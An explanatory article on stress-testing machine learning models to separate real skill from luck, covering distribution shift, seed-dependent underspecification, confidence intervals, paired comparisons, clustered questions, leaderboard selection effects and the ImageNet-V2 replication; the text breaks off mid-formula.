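# Stress-testing AI models with distribution shift and added hard cases to tell skill from luck

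## What lucky performance is, and why an ordinary test can miss it

Stress-testing a machine learning model means evaluating it on inputs designed to check a specific expected behaviour that its ordinary test score does not check. Evaluators do this because a model that scores high on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) may have the skill the benchmark's makers had in mind, or it may have been lucky. To find out which, an evaluator can change the distribution the questions come from, meaning the possible inputs and how often each occurs. The evaluator can also add hard cases, which are items that models in general, or one model in particular, will probably fail. Success that came from luck should shrink or vanish under these changes.

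### What the ordinary test guarantees

A developer collects examples, each an input with its right answer, sets aside a random part of them as a test, and trains the model on the rest. Because the split is random, the training and test examples come from the same distribution, which makes this an in-distribution test. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If the tool were trained on past cases from Broward County, Florida, testing it on new cases from that county would be an in-distribution test, but testing it on cases from another state would not.

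A good held-out score supports a promise about an average. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write P for the training distribution, f for the model and ℓ for a measure of how wrong an answer is. The test estimates

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with input X and right answer Y drawn from P,

which is the model's average error over endless further draws from P. Nothing follows about any other distribution. Nothing follows about a particular sort of input inside P either, because the average can hide it: if one case in a hundred belongs to a rare type and the model fails that type every time, the score drops by a single point.

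### Three ways to be lucky

A student who has revised only half the syllabus is lucky in the questions if the exam happens to cover that half. A language model can also be lucky in its answers, since it may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Data noise is the variation due to which questions were drawn, and prediction noise is the variation due to the model's changing answers. Standard errors measure the size of both.

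Another student notices that in this teacher's multiple-choice papers the longest option is usually right. That is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer on one distribution but not on others that matter. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Winkler and colleagues that an image classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. In a clinic, the classifier would be used before the doctor had decided, so the ink would not be there.

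The remaining kind of luck comes from picking a winner after the test. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, at least one will probably get all ten right, but that record doesn't help predict whether they will call the eleventh correctly. Developers who train many models and keep the top scorer likewise risk choosing one that was lucky. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the smaller version of BERT, a Google language model, 1,000 times on one small task. The 15% of runs that did best on the validation set, the questions used to choose between models, beat the average run on the test set by only 0.09%.

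Fresh questions from the same distribution deal with two of these. A lucky draw rarely repeats, and a model that ranked first because of noise will tend to fall back towards the others on a second test. To expose a shortcut, the distribution has to change, because the longest-option rule works just as well on next year's exam by the same teacher. A larger test from the same distribution only makes the inflated score look more certain.

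Such a change is a distribution shift, a difference between the data distribution a model was trained or first tested on and the one it is now used on. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, as when a clinic starts to see older patients. In label shift, the frequencies of the right answers change but the mix of inputs that goes with each answer stays the same, as when a disease becomes twice as common. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. Lopez-Paz and colleagues give an invented example in which a postcode is associated with reoffending in Broward County but with not reoffending in a county in Idaho.

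### Equal scores, different models

The data alone can explain some shortcuts, such as the one in the ink example. The ink carried information about the doctor's judgement, some of which may not have been visible in the skin, so the most accurate in-distribution model has to use it. Retraining the classifier should produce the same failure. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and accept that it happens. Their claim concerns a different problem, underspecification, in which one training procedure can yield many models that have equal test scores but behave differently elsewhere.

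D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic that has only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. If S of N people are still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows each day by β(S/N)I − I/D. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, while the second predicts under 5%. In their simulation, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

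A deep neural network has millions of unknowns or more. Its training starts from random values and runs through the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing the seed or some equally arbitrary detail, and confirmed that the resulting models scored nearly the same in-distribution. They then ran stress tests to see whether the scores spread more widely. They also checked whether the in-distribution score predicted which models would do well under stress, and whether the differences were systematic or could be noise.

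Their stress tests come in three types. A stratified test divides an existing test set by some feature and scores each subgroup separately. They did this by skin type for ten classifiers of skin conditions. For one skin type (798 images), the models' accuracies differed more than random reshuffling of the skin-type labels would usually produce (p = 0.03). For another (437 images), reshuffling alone could easily account for the spread (p = 0.29). Scores on small subgroups are noisy, so differences between them are weak evidence until someone compares them with the differences that reshuffling produces.

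A shifted test draws its items from a new distribution, for instance by distorting the inputs or collecting them with a different instrument, and reports the average score on them. In a contrastive test, the evaluator changes one thing about an individual input and checks how the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues had 100 BERT models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. On the standard similarity test, all the models did about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the gap in the "man" and "woman" ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model.

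For the vision case, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times with different random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies from the ImageNet-C corruption set, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as high. On copies with the brightness turned up, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The seed evidently mattered much more for some distortions than for others, and a model's ordinary score did not reliably predict its accuracy on any of them.

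The medical case is closer to real use. The model detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, in photographs of the back of the eye. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values used for fine-tuning, the second round of training that fits a general model to a specific task. They then tested all ten on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They scored each version by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test.

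The new-camera set held only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and scores vary more by chance on small sets. A statistical comparison of the two spreads that allowed for this still favoured a real difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007), which is decent but not overwhelming evidence with ten models. The difference is clearer in calibration, the match between a model's stated probability of disease and the actual frequency of disease. Two of the ten models had almost identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar camera types but visibly different ones on the fifth. A hospital that owned the fifth camera could not have used the standard test to choose between them.

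### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test, and pairs of models agreed on average on 93.1% of the labels.

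McCoy and colleagues then gave the same models HANS, a challenge set aimed at three shortcuts that work well on MNLI. The shortcuts are to judge that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words, any unbroken stretch of it, or any complete clause within it. HANS contains items on which each shortcut gives the right answer and items on which it gives the wrong one. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. Random guessing would get half of the items like this right. The 100 models scored between 0% and 66.2% on them, with a mean of 19%. A general tendency to answer "no" cannot explain much of this, because every model also got at least 93% on the word-overlap items where entailment was the correct answer.

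The two groups of models also differ in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that do relatively well on the word-overlap items and the models that fail them lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, these are two valleys of good parameter settings with worse settings in between, and the seed determines which one a training run ends up in.

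D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the seed of pretraining, the long first round of training on general text. They fine-tuned five pretrained models 20 times each. The 100 resulting models scored within about one point of each other on MNLI (83.4% to 84.4%). The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so models that did better on MNLI were hardly more likely to do better on HANS. The pretraining seed also made a difference. Scores on different stress tests were weakly correlated in most cases, so passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

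### Why a spread tells more than a drop

HANS also contains a clear example of uniform failure. On passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers"), all 100 BERT models scored between 0% and 4%. This result and the spread in scores support different conclusions, even though both can look like evidence of shallow learning.

When every model's score drops together, many explanations are possible. The new items may be harder, or some of their labels may be wrong. The training data may contain too few passives, or the shortcut may work so well on that data that any accurate model has to adopt it, as with the surgical ink. Retraining on the same data would probably produce the same failure, so the obvious remedies are different data or a different task.

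A spread between equal-scoring models rules out much of this, because harder items or faulty labels would lower all the models' scores by similar amounts, and here some models scored zero while others got two thirds right. The training procedure can evidently produce a model that handles subject and object at least some of the time, but it can just as easily produce one that does not, and a developer can't tell from MNLI accuracy which one they have. The better model's ability may be real, in which case the developer was lucky to draw its seed. This changes the remedy, since a developer could train several models and choose among them with a stress test, or add a constraint that rules out the shortcut.

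A narrow spread does not rule out luck, because the models may all share a shortcut, as with the passives. A handful of seeds also does not cover every model that the procedure could have produced, which is why D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative indicator.

### Does the seed still matter?

BERT and ResNet-50 are older and far smaller than current systems, but *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports much the same effect in a speech model built on a large language model. Six training runs that differed only in their seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. On Common Voice, a different collection, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points. No run had trained badly, and the LibriSpeech scores did not predict the Common Voice results.

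Sometimes the seed even changes the benchmark score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning runs with identical data, settings and step counts, all tested on the same 1,000 items with no randomness in decoding. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error for a benchmark of that size, which is about ±3.4 points.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), however, found benchmark accuracy largely stable across 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The exceptions were two runs at the largest size that had sudden spikes in training loss. But agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) settling at around 0.5. Models can have the same average score and still give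 different answers, which *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates with two fine-tuned models that both score 60% while only 20% of their predictions overlap.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) helps to reconcile these findings. The researchers trained small language models to turn statements into questions ("My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?") on examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a superficial rule based on word order. They then used a shifted test on which the two rules gave different answers, so a model that had learned the grammar would score 100% and one that had learned the word-order rule would score 0%. Of 80 six-layer models trained on the same mixture of data, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models scored around 70%, apparently because they were too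 small to apply either rule consistently. The extra layers let models apply one rule consistently, but which rule they learned depended on chance.

The same team replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, with random values 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture that contained some multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% on the exam benchmark MMLU and the other scoring 25% (the level of guessing) or higher. The split was not visible in the training losses of the 80 models, which were distributed around a single smooth peak. Much of the split came from answer format, because the models near zero had failed to relearn how to give a valid choice, so it is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge. All 80 versions of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B trained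 on the same mixture scored around the guessing level or better.

Larger models may depend less on the random seed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that some small Pythia models never learn to continue a simple repeated sequence, though others of the same size do. At 160 million and at 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. They found that larger models become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do.

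But the other vision model that D'Amour and colleagues tested was much bigger and had far more training data, and its accuracy still varied between seeds, by 0.09 points on the ordinary test and by 1.9 points on images with distorted contrast. The speech result is consistent with this. Scale plausibly makes skills consistent across seeds when the training data exercise them heavily, but not when the data barely constrain them. Nobody has trained the largest models with enough seeds to check this. Zhao and colleagues call training many of them prohibitively expensive, and the biggest multi-seed pretraining effort that van der Wal and colleagues list is a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models. Anyone who evaluates a frontier model therefore has only one training run to work with, and a stress test of that model provides little evidence about what the same recipe would produce next time.

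## How much of a score chance can explain

Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and later scores 84. Before attributing the first score to skill or the drop to brittleness (the loss of correct answers under changes that should not affect them), an evaluator needs to know how far chance alone could have moved the score. The calculation mostly uses old statistical methods, but choosing the right one is hard because several common choices make a score look much more certain than it is.

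### The interval around one score

If the questions are independent draws from a large pool, and the model would answer a fraction p of the whole pool correctly, its number of right answers behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over many imagined tests of n questions each:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The true accuracy p is unknown, so researchers usually estimate the standard error by using the observed score in its place. For a score of 90 out of 100, this gives √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 84.1% to 95.9%. Over many tests, 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

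The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of independent results approach that curve as the number of results grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many tests of language models have too few questions for this approximation to be reliable. In their simulations, 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. A score of 20 out of 20, for example, gives an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval has no width.

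One replacement they recommend is the Wilson interval. It consists of every accuracy p that would make the observed score s unsurprising, with the standard error worked out from that p instead of from the score:

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For a score of 90 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 82.6% to 94.5%. The lower end is 82.6% because a model with that true accuracy has a standard error of 3.8 points, which puts a score of 90 1.96 standard errors above it. The interval extends further below 90 than above it because scores vary more when true accuracy is near 83% than when it is near 95%. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's true accuracy is above 80%, but not that it is above 85%.

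Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method. It treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand and updates on the answers, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). For 90 out of 100, the middle 95% of that distribution almost coincides with the Wilson interval. The main simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the distribution it assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as high as that of the normal approximation. With thousands of independent questions, the choice of method hardly matters.

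### Right answers from guessing

On a multiple-choice test, some right answers need no knowledge. If each question has C options and the model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/C.

A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test will, on average, guess a quarter of the other 40% correctly and score 70%. For a score s on a test with C options per question, the estimated share of answers the model knows is k = (s − 1/C)/(1 − 1/C), so a score of 25% on a four-option test implies no knowledge. The correction also widens the interval. If the 100 questions above had four options each, a score of 90 would imply that the model knew about 87% of the answers, with an interval from 77% to 93%.

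The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the correction counts part of that success as full knowledge. A model with a firm misconception will do worse than chance on questions that involve it, and the correction gives the model too little credit. The formula also cannot identify which right answers were guesses.

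Some tasks are almost impossible to solve by guessing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But he doubts that this justifies small benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), some of which have fewer than 100 tasks. If success is that improbable, nearly every attempt will fail and the test will yield no information. Once models succeed fairly often, differences between their results produce noise as usual.

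### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

The coin-tossing formula gives the total noise in a score from one answer per question. To see what repeated runs can do about it, the total has to be split in two. Wang writes A(x, ε) for model A's score on question x when the random seed for generating the answer is ε. Then

Var_{x,ε}[A] = Var_x[E_ε[A]] + E_x[Var_ε[A]].

The left side is the total variance, and the right side splits it into data variance (between questions) and prediction variance (between runs on the same question). When answers are simply right or wrong, and the model has probability pᵢ of getting question i right and an average of p̄ over N questions, this becomes

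p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Dividing any of these variances by N and taking the square root gives the matching standard error.

Suppose two models each score about 50% on 100 questions, so both have a standard error of 5 points. The first always gets the same half right. Its error is all data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, so rerunning the test gives the same score and no new information. The second guesses, with a 50% chance of getting each question right. Its error is all prediction noise, which comes from randomness in its answers, so averaging enough reruns will bring its score as close to 50% as needed.

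Real models lie in between. If the evaluator averages K answers to each of N questions, the variance of the score is (data variance + prediction variance/K)/N. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more repeats can bring the cut close to two thirds but no further. On 100 questions, repeats can lower the standard error from 5 points to about 2.9, and reducing it further requires more questions.

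An evaluator who collects ten answers to each of 100 questions and treats them as 1,000 independent results will report a confidence interval that is too narrow. Another mistake is to run the whole test several times and report only the spread of the scores, which leaves out data noise. Wang says that Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, calculated its confidence intervals this way. The spread between runs is the right measure only if only those particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public.

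The spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate even of prediction noise alone. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions and compared this estimate with one based on the variation on each question. The estimate from total scores was about 500 times as variable. It typically misses the true variance by around 70%, while the question-level estimate misses by around 3%.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer, does not solve the problem either. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model's chance of being right is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above a half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging repeated answers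 to each question can no longer reduce it. The score itself may also change. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, their average is 67%, but the temperature-zero score is 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Wang measured both parts of the standard error of the difference between two models, for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems for which he had about 1,000 answers per question, the data part was typically less than half the prediction part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, he compared two training methods applied to the same starting model, and the data part was about a sixth of the prediction part. The balance depends on settings such as temperature. On the coding test CRUXEval, the prediction part dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and the data part at 0.2, while the total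 stayed about the same.

Averaging therefore often helps a lot, but it also changes what the test measures. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. With enough repeats, we could tell that the second is better. With only one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to tell the models apart. If each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

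### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose a second model scores 84 on the same 100 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 4.7 points. The 6-point gap is 1.27 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 20% of the time (p = 0.21).

That calculation wastes information, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. The variance of a difference is

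Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2 Cov[A, B],

and the last term, the covariance, is positive when the models find the same questions hard. The evaluator can use it by working with the difference on each question. Suppose both models get 82 questions right and 8 wrong. They disagree on the other ten, of which the 90-scorer wins eight and the 84-scorer two. The 90 questions on which they agree cannot favour either model. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2, in either direction, is 112/1,024, or about 0.11.

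This is the exact form of McNemar's test, also called the sign test. A normal approximation gives p = 0.058 here, about half the exact value. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for evaluating models at scale, uses the exact form when there are fewer than ten disagreements. At exactly ten, that rule would allow the approximation and make a weak result look close to significant. The exact test takes very little computation, so there is little reason to use anything else at this size.

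The number of disagreements matters as much as the gap. A gap of 6 points from a split of 6 to 0 gives p = 0.03, but the same gap from a split of 16 to 10 gives p = 0.33. Two published totals are therefore not enough to judge a comparison. Developers who want others to check their claims need to release the result for each question.

Pairing and averaging work best together. HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, has only 164 questions, and Wang worked out the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level between two typical models that score around 50%:

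| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Readers who have only the total scores can estimate the paired standard error of a difference with a rule of thumb from Wang's model pairs. With one answer per question, it is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the example above, they are 3.1 and 3.0 points. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, because the two models' lucky guesses do not fall on the same questions.

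A result of p = 0.11 does not show that the models are equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point gap at this rate of disagreement, an evaluator would need about 210 shared questions, or about 490 if each model had its own set. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares required sizes like these with the actual sizes of benchmarks, for 40 comparisons between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

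The same arithmetic applies to one model on two tests. If a model answers 90 of 100 ordinary questions correctly and 84 of 100 unrelated stress-test questions, the drop is well within chance by the unpaired calculation. If each stress-test question is an edited version of an ordinary one, the evaluator can pair each original with its edit and will usually need far fewer questions to detect the same drop.

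### Questions that share a source

All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Often they are not: a reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to get several of them wrong together. For such clustered items, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. With n questions in all, s_{i,c} for the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ for the average, it is

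SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄)).

The added sum covers every pair of questions within a cluster. It is positive when the model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, and about zero when its results on them are unrelated. If the model's answers within a cluster are always all right or all wrong, each cluster counts as a single question.

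Miller calculated both the ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10.

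Stress tests are especially prone to large chance swings in score, because an easy way to make one is to write a few templates and vary them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of each school maths problem by changing details such as names and numbers. A small mathematics model repeatedly answered sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about equally wide, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

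A formula from survey sampling explains most of this. If each source supplies m questions, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten questions per template, the factor is 7.7, so 100 questions are worth about 13 independent ones. The measured increase was even larger because the comparison set of 100 templates came from a limited pool and so varied less than the formula assumes. Sharing a source mattered less for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. There, ρ was typically around 0.03, and 40 tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 random ones.

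Clustered standard errors are less reliable on a concentrated test because they estimate the variation between sources from the few sources in the test. Qiu tried the version that resamples whole templates or repositories. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. His remedy is to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and widen the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. The remedy did not work for a more lenient measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates was still only 76%.

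Bowyer and colleagues also criticize clustered standard errors on small tests. They propose a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy, and in their simulations it was the only method with the right coverage at every size. However, they generated the data from that same model, so Qiu's test on real results is more informative about practice.

### Twenty candidates and one winner

A p-value of 0.05 means that two equally good models would produce a difference at least this large one time in twenty. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and if all thirteen were equally good, about four pairs would still appear to differ at that level. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, compares 78 pairs using Holm's correction. The smallest p-value has to fall below 0.05/78, or about 0.0006, the next smallest below 0.05/77, and so on until one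 fails. The researchers also resample whole problems, because results on the same problem in different programming languages are correlated. One of their two competitions has only ten problems, so they warn that these tests have little power to find real differences. An evaluator who splits a stress test into 20 subgroups and looks for one where the model does badly needs the same correction, because at the 5% level there is a 64% chance of finding at least one by luck if the subgroups are independent.

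Picking the model with the highest score biases that score upward. Suppose that 20 models all have a true accuracy of 85% and each answers 100 questions, with independent results. Each score has a standard error of 3.6 points, and an exact binomial calculation puts the highest of the 20 at a little over 91% on average. A single model has about a 10% chance of scoring 90 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 88%.

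A confidence interval around the winner's score does not account for the winner having been picked as the best of 20. In about four such contests out of ten, the winner scores 92 or more, and its Wilson interval then excludes the true value of 85%. The 90 out of 100 at the start of this calculation is therefore weaker evidence of skill if it was the best of 20 scores than if the developer tested only one model, and readers can't tell from the score alone which happened.

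In practice the inflation is usually smaller. Candidates normally answer the same questions, so their luck is partly shared, and if their results have a correlation of 0.5, the expected winning score drops to about 90%. If the candidates differ in skill, the winner is also likely to be one of the better ones. Testing the winner again on fresh questions removes the remaining inflation. Choosing test items by a noisy result creates the same kind of bias. If the evaluator picks items that a model failed, the bias makes that model's score too low.

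### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users see two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the votes into ratings, much like those in chess. On the usual scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of match-ups. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many unreleased versions on the leaderboard and publish only one version's score. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten.

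The researchers did not have the scores of those private versions, so outsiders cannot say how much Meta gained. Instead, they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. More than half of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this interest.

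LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many versions as capacity allows. It pointed out that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals. It also rejected the paper's simulation, which had shown large gains from private testing, arguing that the variance used was arbitrary. That criticism has some force, and the paper is also inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

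The overlapping intervals do not refute the charge, because a developer who can publish the higher of two ratings for the same model gains from the chance difference between them. The ratings in the experiment had margins of roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the highest rating among 27 equally good models would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points fits a standard error of about 5, so much of the disagreement depends on how many votes each version receives before the developer chooses.

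New votes remove this part of the gain, provided the published rating keeps counting them. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. But the versions may also differ in how much Arena's voters like them, and that advantage will last. LMArena considers it a benefit that developers can find their best model this way. Singh and colleagues fear that developers will fit their models to Arena's particular users and prompts. More votes from the same users cannot settle this disagreement, because the chosen model would keep its high rating either way.

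### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Every method above treats the test questions as a sample from what Miller calls an unseen, infinite "super-population", and estimates the model's average score on it. None of them can detect a shortcut that works throughout that population.

Suppose the longest-option rule gives the right answer to 90% of the questions on a test of 10,000 four-option questions. A model that always follows the rule scores about 90%, with an interval from 89.4% to 90.6%. Its answers never vary, so there is no prediction noise. Correcting for guessing gives an estimate that it knows 87% of the answers. In a paired comparison, its lead over a model that understands the subject and scores 84% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

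The 10,000 questions form a single cluster because they share one source, the habits of the people who wrote them. A correction for shared sources needs at least two sources to compare, and without them the intervals can be badly wrong. Qiu's resampled intervals, for example, never contained the true score when all the tasks came from one repository. To find out how much of the 90% depends on the writers' habits, an evaluator needs questions that don't reflect those habits.

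## New questions collected by the original procedure

The mildest way to change a test is to have new people collect new questions by the original procedure. This removes any advantage a model gained from seeing the old questions, or from developers repeatedly adjusting the model to score well on them. But the new questions may repeat patterns that the procedure encourages, so they cannot expose every shortcut.

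### A second ImageNet

For most of the 2010s, vision researchers compared models on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and often also used them to tune their models. To find out whether the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNet-V2. They searched Flickr, the photo site that was the main source of the original validation set, for the names of the 1,000 classes. They took only photographs from the period just after the original collection ended, and gathered 208,145 candidates.

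Many candidates did not clearly show the right object. As in the original ImageNet procedure, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to click on the images in a grid of 48 that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who clicked on it is called its selection frequency. This is high when people easily recognise the object and low when the image is confusing or doesn't belong to the class. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the same workers judged both old and new images.

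To match the new set to the old, Recht and colleagues then sorted the original images in each class into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that bin. They also removed errors and near-duplicates by hand, and ran no classifier on the images until the set was final. The 10,000 new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the originals, so if anything they looked slightly easier.

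Accuracy nevertheless fell by about 11 to 14 points. The model that originally ranked first dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early neural network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. The original top model came third, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

### The case against overfitting

Write A for accuracy, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the distributions behind them. The drop then has three parts:

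A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′).

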